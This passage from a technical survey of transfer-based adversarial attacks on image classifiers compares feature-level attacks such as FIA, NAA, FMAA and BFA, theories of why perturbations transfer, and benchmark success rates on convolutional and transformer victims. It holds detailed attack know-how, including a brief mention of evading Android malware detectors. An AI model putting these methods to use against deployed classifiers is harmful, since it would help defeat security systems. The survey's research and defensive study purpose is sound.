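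FIA transferred best with a mask rate (the share of pixels dropped) of 20% to 30% on undefended victims and about 10% on adversarially trained ones. At 50%, the masks destroyed too much of the object and success fell sharply. Using more masks helped, with diminishing returns, up to the 40 that Wang, Guo and colleagues tried. Their main experiments used a different mask rate for each type of victim, so an attacker who does not know whether the victim has a defence would have to guess which rate to use.

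### Attribution along a path: NAA

A gradient can underestimate a feature's importance when the class score saturates, meaning it stops rising as the feature increases. Suppose the score equals the feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole score. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 recovers the full score of 1.

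Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, apply this idea to feature maps. Their attack, NAA, follows a straight path from a baseline image x′, which is black, to the clean image x. It assigns to feature j the share of the network's output F that passes through this feature along the path:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

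The derivatives are evaluated at the image x′ + α(x − x′), and i indexes the pixel values. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), which is close to F(x) if the network's score for the black image is near zero.

Computing the formula directly would take a separate gradient for every feature, nearly a million at each point on the path by Zhang and colleagues' estimate. They assume that ∂F/∂hⱼ, which depends on the later layers, and the derivatives of hⱼ, which depend on the earlier layers, are uncorrelated along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages:

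Aⱼ ≈ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′)) · IAⱼ

IAⱼ is the average of ∂F/∂hⱼ over n points on the path, so each point now needs only one gradient. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the two parts of the network are independent, but both factors depend on the same image and can vary together as it brightens. If they do, the approximate attributions may not add up to the output.

With the settings used in the main experiments, NAA minimises (h(x\*) − h(x′)) · IA. The black image's features, h(x′), are constant, so this is FIA's loss with IA in place of Δ. The points on the path are darker copies of the photograph, so in practice NAA differs from FIA mainly in averaging gradients over dimmed images instead of masked ones. Lin and colleagues had already averaged pixel gradients over dimmed images in much the same way.

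Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ε = 16, ten steps and n = 30. They attacked Mixed_5b on Inception-v3, Mixed_5e on Inception-v4, Conv2d_4a on Inception-ResNet-v2 and the end of the second block on ResNet-152. When images crafted on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, the success rate was 41.1% for MI-FGSM, 83.2% for FIA and 85.0% for NAA. NAA beat FIA by an average of 2.9 percentage points over all twelve pairs of undefended networks and 10.6 points on adversarially trained target networks.

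In further ablations, Zhang and colleagues tested whether some attributions should count more than others. They multiplied the negative attributions by a factor γ, and success peaked at γ = 1, where positive and negative attributions count equally. They also applied logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials to emphasise small or large attributions, but the plain linear version transferred best. Using more points on the path helped, but increased computation proportionally.

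*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one that follows adversarial changes to the image. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and ε = 16/255, DANAA succeeded 57.7% of the time on average against seven undefended models, compared with 40.4% for NAA and 39.4% for FIA. Since NAA barely improved on FIA, the choice of images over which gradients are averaged seems to matter more than the attribution formula.

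### Patch masks: RPA

The Random Patch Attack (RPA) uses the same loss as FIA but different masks. FIA drops individual pixels, so every part of the object stays partly visible in each copy of the image. RPA blacks out whole patches of several sizes and averages the gradients over the masked copies. Each copy is missing some parts of the object, so the average includes gradients computed when the network had to rely on the other parts.

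In the same benchmark, RPA averaged 65.3%, 26 points more than FIA. Its success on the surrogate was slightly lower (95.1% compared with 98.0%). This is strong evidence that the type of mask matters, though the two implementations may also differ in other settings.

### Momentum in the weights: FMAA

FIA and NAA compute their weights from the clean image and keep them throughout the attack. As the image changes, so do its features, and the original weights may become outdated. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, therefore recompute the weights at every step and add them to a running sum:

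βₜ₊₁ = λ · βₜ + Gₜ / ‖Gₜ‖₁

Gₜ is the average gradient with respect to the features over 30 masked copies of the current image. The attack, FMAA, then minimises Σⱼ βⱼ · hⱼ(x\*) with MI-FGSM. FMAA is the most direct combination of the momentum and feature-level families because it uses momentum both in β, which sets the direction in feature space, and in g, which sets the direction of the pixel changes.

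The paper's formula for Gₜ uses the training loss, such as cross-entropy. Because the attack minimises its objective, this would push the image towards the correct class. The method makes sense if Gₜ is instead the gradient of the correct class's logit, as in FIA, or if the implementation reverses the sign.

He and colleagues used the NIPS 2017 images with ε = 16, ten steps and λ = 1.1. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, average success on eight other undefended networks was 37.3% for MI-FGSM, 58.9% for VMI-FGSM, 74.5% for FIA and 84.5% for FMAA. FMAA attacked an earlier layer of Inception-v3, Conv_4a, than the one published for FIA, which might account for some of the gain. But with Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogate, FMAA used FIA's published layer and still outperformed FIA by about ten points. With VGG-16 as surrogate, FIA already averaged 95.5%, and FMAA improved on it by two points.

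FMAA requires much more computation than FIA, with 310 gradient computations per image compared with 40. It computes gradients for 30 masked copies at each of ten steps, plus one gradient per step to update the pixels. He and colleagues did not compare the attacks using equal amounts of computation. Extra computation alone probably does not explain FMAA's gain over FIA, because FIA improves little with more than 30 masks.

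FMAA works best at λ = 1.1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outdated weights are the problem. At this value, old gradients count for more than new ones. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image has 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.4 times the weight of the latest. With λ = 0, the attack uses only up-to-date weights, but it transferred less well than with λ between 1.0 and 1.5. Success also fell when λ was much larger, because the first gradient then dominates and FMAA approaches FIA. As with the decay factor in MI-FGSM, the best setting lies between using only the latest gradient and using only the first. FMAA's gain may therefore come mostly from averaging over more varied images, and less from updating the weights as the features change.

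### Separating private from shared features: BFA

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents BFA, an attack that addresses how features specific to the surrogate can still have stable weights. BFA runs I-FGSM on the surrogate and computes feature weights from the intermediate images. Because I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate, these images have probably lost much of the support from features that only the surrogate uses. The correct class would then depend more on the remaining features, which other networks are more likely to share, so gradients from these images should give the shared features more weight.

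BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative weights separately. NAA's γ had a similar purpose but brought no benefit, so BFA's improvement probably comes mainly from how it computes the weights. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, BFA succeeded on 98.4% of images on the ResNet-50 surrogate, 94.1% on VGG-16 and 84.8% on Inception-v3. Its average success rate over the seven undefended victims was 80.7%, twice FIA's.

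### Changing the features first: P2FA

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, object that earlier feature-level attacks take many steps in pixel space but effectively only one in feature space. In FIA, for example, each of the ten pixel steps pushes the features in the same direction, −Δ, because the weights in its loss are fixed. More steps move the features further without correcting the direction. FMAA partly avoids this problem by updating its weights.

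P2FA repeatedly changes the features directly, guided by their importance. It then inverts the result by searching for an image whose features are close to the altered ones. The inversion limits the attack, because there may be no image within the perturbation budget that has exactly those features.

In the benchmark, P2FA fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on every image and had an average success rate of 79.6% on the seven undefended victims, about a percentage point below BFA. It did better than BFA on VGG-16, at 97.9%, but worse on the vision transformer ViT, at 43.7% to BFA's 52.7%.

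### How much depends on MI-FGSM

FIA, NAA and FMAA all use MI-FGSM with μ = 1 to update the pixels. Wang, Ge and colleagues also use MI-FGSM by default for feature-level attacks, including RPA, BFA and P2FA, unless an attack has its own update rule. Most of the success rates for this family therefore come from attacks that combine a feature-level loss with momentum.

The papers on FIA, NAA and FMAA report no runs with plain I-FGSM, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain without momentum. He and colleagues tested λ = 0, but that setting removes momentum only from the feature weights and keeps it in the pixel updates.

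The comparisons with MI-FGSM still rule out momentum as the main reason for FIA's lead. Both attacks use the same update rule, number of steps and budget, yet FIA's transfer success rate from Inception-v3 was 37 points higher. NRDM, which relies on plain feature distance, also used momentum in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but its success rate on Inception-v4 was 61.3%, 22 points below FIA's.

A rough calculation suggests that FIA would keep much of its lead without momentum. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, I-FGSM's success rate averaged about 20% in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and momentum added about 25 points. To lose its whole lead over I-FGSM, FIA would have to fall from 74% to about 20% without momentum, more than twice the 25 points that momentum added to I-FGSM.

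Momentum may matter less for FIA than for an attack on the classification loss. FIA pushes the features in a fixed direction, so its pixel gradient changes only because the derivatives of the features change. The gradient of the classification loss also changes with the surrogate's classifier. FIA's steps should therefore cancel less often, leaving less for momentum to correct. ILA offers some support, since adding momentum to its baseline attack slightly reduced its transfer.

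Momentum might even make attacks less successful against defended models. Wang, Guo and colleagues removed it from PIM, a competing attack that spreads its noise over patches, because PIM's inventors had warned of this effect. They kept momentum in FIA without testing a version that lacked it.

### Layers and transformers

A weakness of all these attacks is that how well they transfer depends on the choice of layer. Like ILA, they transfer best from the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues found this with NAA on Inception-v3, and Wang, Guo and colleagues found it with FIA on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that this happens because early layers have not yet learned the concepts of the classes and late layers are too specific to one network.

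A network has several middle layers, and FIA's inventors chose among them by testing how well the attacks transferred to other models. The published success rates therefore depend on some knowledge that a real attacker would lack, though the attacker might make up for it by testing on other public models or using a rule like Huang and colleagues'. Attacking several layers at once might also reduce the risk of a bad choice. He and colleagues tested seven combinations of layers with FMAA, and the best ones included middle layers.

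The gains also depend on the surrogate and the victim. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, FIA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate averaged only five percentage points more than MI-FGSM on the seven undefended victims. It did worse than MI-FGSM on two transformers, with a success rate of 12.6% compared with 14.5% on ViT, and 19.9% compared with 22.5% on PiT. Later attacks do better, but BFA's success rate still fell from 94.1% on VGG-16 to 52.7% on ViT. Features important to a convolutional network are apparently a poor guide to those a transformer uses.

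*Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) describes a similar loss of transfer between convolutional networks, transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks built from fully connected layers). To counter it, Wu and Luo rearrange the surrogate's features during the attack, without adding parameters.

Attacks that use importance weights have largely not been tested in the reverse direction, from a transformer surrogate to other networks. The original experiments with FIA, NAA and FMAA all used convolutional surrogates. ILPD, another feature-level attack, can work from a transformer, but it does not estimate the importance of individual features. Attention in a transformer mixes information between patches from the first layers on, so a high weight at one position does not necessarily mean that the object is there. FIA's weights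 may therefore be less useful on a transformer if they depend on a clear link between position and object.

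## Why perturbations transfer and what limits them

Momentum and feature-level attacks depend on some property that the surrogate and victim models share. Researchers have looked for this property in the models' gradients, the curvature of their loss surfaces and their training data.

### Gradient alignment

For a small perturbation p, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the victim's loss J_v as

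J_v(x + p) ≈ J_v(x) + p · ∇J_v(x)

The loss therefore rises by roughly the inner product of the perturbation and the victim's gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, insert the perturbation that an attacker would compute on a surrogate with loss J_s. If the budget ε limits the L2 norm, the best choice to first order is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. It raises the victim's loss by

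ε · ‖∇J_v(x)‖₂ · cos(∇J_s(x), ∇J_v(x))

A white-box attack follows the victim's own gradient, for which the cosine is 1, so the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients is the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that the transfer attack achieves. For sign steps, this fraction is 2a − 1, where a is the share of the victim's total absolute gradient that falls on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. If a is 55%, the transfer attack achieves a tenth of the white-box increase.

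Poor alignment helps explain why transfer depends so heavily on ε. If a white-box attack needs a budget ε₀ to fool the victim, a transfer attack with a cosine similarity of 0.1 needs about 10ε₀. Undefended networks often have a very small ε₀, so a poorly aligned perturbation can succeed at 16/255 but fail at 4/255.

Demontis and colleagues tested the argument on classifiers that separate handwritten eights from nines. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits. For each type of classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM) or a small neural network, they trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complicated fits to the training data. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error.

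The strongly regularised models made better surrogates on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data. They were also harder to fool as victims, because their loss gradients were smaller. To explain their advantage as surrogates, Demontis and colleagues retrained each type of model on ten different samples of data and measured how much the loss on an image varied between the retrained versions. Attacks transferred less well from the models whose loss varied more. If a maximum of the loss disappears when the attacker retrains the same kind of model on similar data, the victim probably does not have it either. This supports Dong and colleagues' view that attacks overfit to the surrogate, though the models tested were much smaller than ImageNet networks. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could add up to 30 features, such as permissions, to a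 malicious app.

Attacks also transfer to victims that have no useful gradient. Small perturbations built on most of the other digit classifiers fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees. In one tree, a node separated eights from nines by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack with an L2 limit changes almost every pixel, so it crosses many such thresholds. Random forests were much harder to fool on the Android data, where the attack changed only a few features. Transfer can therefore result from a victim's fragility as well as from its similarity to the surrogate.

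Gradient alignment at the clean image cannot explain why one attack transfers better than another between the same two models. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM start from the same gradient, yet MI-FGSM transferred much better in Dong and colleagues' experiments. For iterative attacks, the two models' gradients have to stay aligned along the whole path. Li and colleagues' measurements fit this, since ILPD transferred better than I-FGSM and its gradients stayed closer to the victim's than I-FGSM's did.

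### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

In *TRS* (2021), Yang and colleagues prove bounds on the probability that a targeted attack fools both models. They call a model β-smooth if its loss gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between those inputs. Let c_min and c_max be the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels.

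The lower bound assumes that both models are β-smooth and that the attack fools the surrogate with a given probability. Yang and colleagues simplify it to C − k√(1 − c_min), where c_min is the lowest similarity between the two models' gradients on any input, and C and k depend on the budget, the models' ordinary error rates and their curvature. More similar gradients therefore raise the guaranteed transfer rate. If one of the victim's constants is close to zero, as Yang and colleagues assume, the bound is positive only when c_min exceeds 0.5, so a single input with similarity of 0.5 or less makes it uninformative.

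The upper bound also assumes that neither model's gradient ever exceeds a norm of B:

P(transfer) ≤ (L_s + L_v) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + c_max)/2)) − βε²)

L_s and L_v are the models' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either model gives for the target label on any clean image. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive. Lower curvature, smaller gradients and less similar gradients all reduce the possible transfer.

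The bound covers only small budgets. The factor in brackets is 2 when the gradients can coincide and about 1.71 when c_max is zero, so, leaving curvature aside, orthogonal gradients extend the range of budgets the bound covers by only 17%. Within a budget ε, each loss can change by at most εB, so even a white-box attack on a confident model needs ε to be at least about ℓ_min/2B. Transfer experiments on undefended networks usually allow several times the budget a white-box attack needs, so they fall outside the bound's range. The upper bound is also the same for every attack within the budget, so it cannot explain what momentum or a feature-level loss adds.

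Experiments support the role of smoothness. If gradients change direction quickly, two models with orthogonal gradients at one image may not have orthogonal gradients at nearby images, and their decision boundaries can still run close together. Yang and colleagues found that attacks still transferred readily among networks trained with GAL, which trains several networks together and penalises similar gradients. Their own method, TRS, also penalises large gradients around each image, and it reduced transfer. On CIFAR-10, white-box PGD at ε = 0.01 left the TRS ensemble with 50.5% accuracy and a version without the smoothness penalty with 0.0%. These accuracy figures are only indirect evidence, because they measure resistance to white-box attacks rather than transfer.

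### Shared fragile features

Alignment and smoothness do not explain why separately trained networks would have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to the training data. It defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over images x is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each image within the budget to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

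To find out whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class at random, such as cat.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. They stored the result with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

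The new network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and ordinary training gave 95.3%. It had learned something about real images of each class from perturbations that people can barely see. In a stricter version, a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one, so every dog, for example, was relabeled as a cat. Training then linked the visible features to the wrong labels, but the network's test accuracy was still 43.7%.

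The stricter version addresses an objection by Gabriel Goh, who found that perturbations in the random version also contain a little robust information about the new label. Under the stricter version's fixed rule, each image's robust features still belong to its original class, so a model that relies on them has lower test accuracy.

If fragile features come from the data, networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Five architectures are a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

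Some adversarial examples do not exploit such features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify real images. Some perturbations therefore exploit errors specific to one model, much like the surrogate-specific maxima that momentum and sampling are meant to avoid. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

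The relabelling experiment changes how to interpret feature-level attacks. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, separately trained networks picked up the same imperceptible patterns, whereas FIA was designed on the expectation that such patterns would be specific to one network and features of the object would be shared. FIA can still work, because its masks keep any stable gradient, whether or not a person could see the pattern behind it. A high FIA weight is therefore weak evidence that a feature describes the object. Even a feature that responds to something visible, such as fur, is non-robust if small perturbations reliably make it count against the correct class.

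### Victims with hand-designed features

If attacks exploit patterns in the data, they should also affect classifiers that do not learn their own features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which divide an image into cells and record the directions of the edges in each one. They built adversarial examples on VGG-16 and passed their HOG descriptions to four simple classifiers. FGSM at 4/255 lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, compared with 14.4% for AlexNet, a convolutional network.

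These figures overstate the effect of the attack, because Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy on the images they had used to train the classifiers. A classifier that has memorised its training images can fail on a slightly changed copy even if the change is random. The table compares the results with cross-validated accuracy, measured on clean images left out of training. All values are in percent and use the same HOG settings; guessing would give 10%.

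| Victim | Clean, cross-validated | Clean, training images | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 13.9 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 14.9 |
| Linear SVM | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 | 17.7 |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 13.2 |

The kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, which is about its accuracy on new clean images. The linear SVM gives better evidence because it had hardly memorised anything, and it still lost about 15 points at 4/255. At 8/255, all four classifiers fell well below their cross-validated accuracy. Perturbations from a neural network can therefore damage hand-designed features, but showing how much of the damage is specific to the attack would require a comparison with random noise of the same size.

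FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues call this a reversal of the usual order and suggest that PGD overfits to VGG-16. However, FGSM had already outperformed I-FGSM in most of Dong and colleagues' tests on unknown networks. FGSM may also do more damage because its larger perturbation disturbs more edges.

### Slightly robust surrogates

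An attacker can also improve transfer by training a different surrogate without changing the attack. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) used slightly robust surrogates for targeted transfer attacks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied why adversarial training with a small budget improves a surrogate while a large budget makes it worse.

Zhang and colleagues use two opposing effects to explain why transfer improves and then declines as the surrogate's adversarial training budget grows. Adversarial training penalises a loss that rises steeply near the training images, which reduces curvature. They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the pixels, and it fell quickly at small budgets and then levelled off. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of ordinary victim models fell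 steadily as the budget grew. At small budgets the added smoothness outweighs the drop in similarity, but at larger budgets similarity keeps falling with little further gain in smoothness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural images, so the surrogate in effect learns from different data.

The next table shows how the surrogate's training affected transfer on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the attack was PGD. Each success rate is a percentage averaged over three training runs.

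| Surrogate training | VGG-16, 4/255 | VGG-16, 8/255 | VGG-16, 16/255 | MobileNetV2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.2 | 28.7 | 61.7 | 49.3 |
| Label smoothing | 6.8 | 13.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training | 14.7 | 52.1 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| SAM | 22.8 | 58.7 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 26.3 | 68.5 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| SAM + Jacobian regularisation | 32.7 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 96.6 |

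Adversarially training the surrogate raised success on VGG-16 by 35 points at 16/255 but only 3.5 at 4/255. This fits the theory, in which the effect of curvature grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so the direction of the gradient at the clean image matters more for small perturbations. Results on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 were mixed. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, adversarial training raised success on VGG-16 from 42.3% to 50.3% but lowered it on DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%.

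Smoothness alone does not make a good surrogate. Label smoothing, which trains a network on less certain labels, reduced curvature on both datasets but also reduced gradient similarity, and transfer fell by more than half on VGG-16 at 8/255. SAM, which looks for weights in a flat region of the training loss, reduced curvature less than Jacobian regularisation, which penalises sensitivity to the pixels. But SAM preserved similarity better, and combining the two methods beat either alone on VGG-16 at all three budgets.

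These results also count against a simple version of the robust-feature explanation. If robust features were shared more widely than fragile ones, adversarial training should make the surrogate's gradients more similar to the victim's, but the similarity fell. Zhang and colleagues' account is not settled either. They note a conflict with an earlier large study in real-world settings, which found no strong correlation between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation.

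### What an optimiser cannot supply

A simple example shows how much an attacker could achieve with better optimisation. In this example, the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that it shares with the victim's gradient and a private part of length 3. The victim's gradient is the sum of the same shared part and a different private part, also of length 3. The three parts are at right angles to one another, so the cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1/(√10 · √10) = 0.10.

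If the attack averages gradients over 20 nearby inputs, and the surrogate's private part varies independently among them, averaging shrinks that part from 3 to 3/√20 ≈ 0.67 and raises the cosine similarity to 0.26. Even removing all of the surrogate's private part would raise the similarity to only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The remaining gap comes from the victim's private part, and the surrogate's gradients contain no information about it. Using more surrogates would help the attacker estimate the shared part but would not raise this limit. In Qiu and colleagues' bound, the term for disagreement between the models sets a similar limit.

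The success rate can still be high despite the ceiling. An alignment of 0.32 is enough whenever the budget is more than about three times what a white-box attack needs. The ceiling matters most when the budget is small, the victim is hard to fool, or the victim has little in common with the surrogate.

Missing information about the victim doesn't explain every failed transfer. Zhang and colleagues retrained their surrogates adversarially without using any information about VGG-16, yet the same PGD attack's success rose from 61.7% to 96.5%. Most of the original failures at that budget occurred because the ordinary surrogate made poor use of information the attacker already had.

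A guarantee of success requires information from the victim itself. *Contract And Conquer* obtains this guarantee by querying the victim and training a surrogate on the labels it returns. The attack starts with 300 images labelled by the victim, runs MI-FGSM on the surrogate and submits the result to the victim. If the image doesn't fool the victim, the attacker adds it and the victim's label to the training data, narrows the search region and trains a new surrogate. The proof bounds the number of rounds needed, assuming that each surrogate reproduces all the victim's recorded labels with some margin of confidence. MI-FGSM doesn't change between rounds, but each failed attempt adds a training example on which the victim and the previous surrogate disagreed.

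## How much of the gap closes on undefended image classifiers

The original tests of these attacks used different images, surrogates and victims, so their results can't be combined into one measure of progress. Benchmarks rerun many attacks under shared conditions. The broadest, by Wang, Ge and colleagues, uses 1,000 labelled ImageNet-compatible photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Each iterative attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255, with a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255. The surrogate is normally ResNet-50. The undefended victims are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

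### One surrogate and seven victims

Wang, Ge and colleagues report averages over thirteen models, including the surrogate and five defences. The averages in the table below cover only the seven undefended victims. The gap is the surrogate-based gap, S − T, and the last column gives the share of I-FGSM's gap that each attack removes. Rates are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Attack | Surrogate | Mean of seven victims | Gap | Share of I-FGSM's gap removed |
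|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 19.6 | 80.0 | – |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 34.3 | 65.6 | 18% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 54.6 | 45.0 | 44% |
| EMI-FGSM | 100.0 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 48% |
| PGN | 98.7 | 75.7 | 23.0 | 71% |
| MEF | 99.3 | 86.7 | 12.6 | 84% |
| FIA | 98.0 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 27% |
| BFA | 98.4 | 80.7 | 17.7 | 78% |

Momentum alone removes less than a fifth of the gap. The attacks that also sample gradients around the image remove 44% to 84% of it. FIA and BFA run on top of MI-FGSM, so their rows include the effect of momentum. FIA narrows MI-FGSM's gap by only seven points, and about two of those come from FIA's lower success on the surrogate.

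The benchmark does not give a white-box rate for every victim, but its other experiments suggest that the victim-based gap would be similar. When the attacker computed gradients on all four convolutional networks at once, MI-FGSM fooled each of them at least 99.4% of the time. Two attacks that used ViT as the surrogate fooled it on every image, so its low rates under transfer arise because the attacker does not have its weights.

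Some of the printed averages for feature-level attacks don't match the rates in their rows. FIA's printed average over all thirteen models is 38.6%, but the rates in its row average 41.0%. BFA's printed average is 71.6%, but its rates average 71.1%. The means in the table come from the individual rates. The benchmark is also not fully independent of the attacks it ranks, since Xiaosen Wang co-invented VMI-FGSM and Zhijin Ge co-invented PGN, but MEF, which came from another group, ranks above both.

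### Convolutional and transformer victims

The results differ greatly between the two kinds of network, which the average over seven victims doesn't show. The next table gives the results for each kind separately, in percent, and adds the easiest and hardest individual victims for most of these attacks.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
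| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | 84.7 | 76.9 | 44.4 | 25.2 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 86.8 | 67.3 | 50.1 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 68.4 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.7 |

Momentum adds 20 points against convolutional networks and 10 against transformers. FIA gains another 9.5 points over MI-FGSM on convolutional networks, but only two on transformers. Even MEF, whose gap averages 12.6 points, has a gap of 31 points on ViT.

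The choice of victim models can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. EMI-FGSM beats VMI-FGSM by 12 points on convolutional networks but loses to it by two on transformers. Testing only Inception and ResNet victims would have hidden this reversal. It may occur because VMI-FGSM's random sampling is less tied to the surrogate's architecture than EMI-FGSM's sampling along a line.

Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks seems easier than the reverse. With ViT as surrogate, ATT, an attack designed for transformers, fooled the four convolutional networks on an average of 70.1% of images and the other three transformers on 75.0%. Wang, Ge and colleagues did not report plain MI-FGSM from ViT, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from the surrogate and how much from the attack.

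### Transforming the input

Another family of attacks alters the image before each gradient computation and keeps the momentum rule and the loss unchanged. DI resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size, and SI dims it. Admix blends in a small part of a photograph from another class. Newer attacks make stronger or more local changes. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. DeCoWA warps the image elastically, and L2T learns which combination of changes to apply at each step.

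Wang, Ge and colleagues ran these attacks with MI-FGSM as the update rule, so the gains in the next table are in addition to any gain from momentum. All rates are in percent.

| Attack | Surrogate | Mean of seven victims | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, no transformation | 99.9 | 34.3 | 14.5 |
| SI | 100.0 | 48.5 | 24.5 |
| DI | 98.7 | 50.9 | 27.5 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 61.1 | 32.5 |
| DEM | 99.9 | 76.4 | 48.2 |
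| DeCoWA | 92.6 | 81.8 | 59.8 |
| BSR | 99.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| L2T | 99.5 | 85.5 | 63.2 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 96.5 | 90.6 |

OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization) is the strongest attack in the benchmark on these victims. It combines many transformations with random noise around the adversarial example and accumulates the resulting gradients, so it resembles both DI and the neighbour-sampling attacks. From a single ResNet-50, it leaves an average gap of 3.3 points, 96% smaller than I-FGSM's, and it beats MEF on ViT by 22 points. At this budget, the victim's architecture is much less of an obstacle than it appears from the momentum results.

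OPS and MI-FGSM used the same ResNet-50 surrogate, so most of MI-FGSM's failures at 16/255 must come from poor use of the surrogate, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with retrained surrogates. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' view that each transformation in effect creates another surrogate, though the benchmark does not test that explanation. The OPS result comes from one surrogate and one budget, so it gives little evidence of what would happen at 4/255.

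DeCoWA does better on all three convolutional victims than on its own surrogate, reaching 98.7% on VGG-16 (a gap of −6.1 points) and 92.6% on ResNet-50. The warping seems to weaken the attack on the network that supplied the gradients and strengthen it on others.

### Several surrogates

Attacking an ensemble of surrogates also adds variety. Wang, Ge and colleagues computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, leaving the four transformers as the unknown, undefended targets. MI-FGSM with a plain average over the surrogates succeeded on 54.4% of images against the transformers, compared with 22.8% using ResNet-50 alone.

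Three more surrogates thus added 32 points, but better use of one surrogate can add more. On the same four transformers, BFA reached 73.5%, MEF 81.6% and OPS 94.8% from ResNet-50 alone. The best ensemble attack, MBA, reached 71.0%. It fine-tunes a surrogate and samples several versions of its weights. The benchmark has no results for MEF or OPS on an ensemble, so how far the gains add up is unknown.

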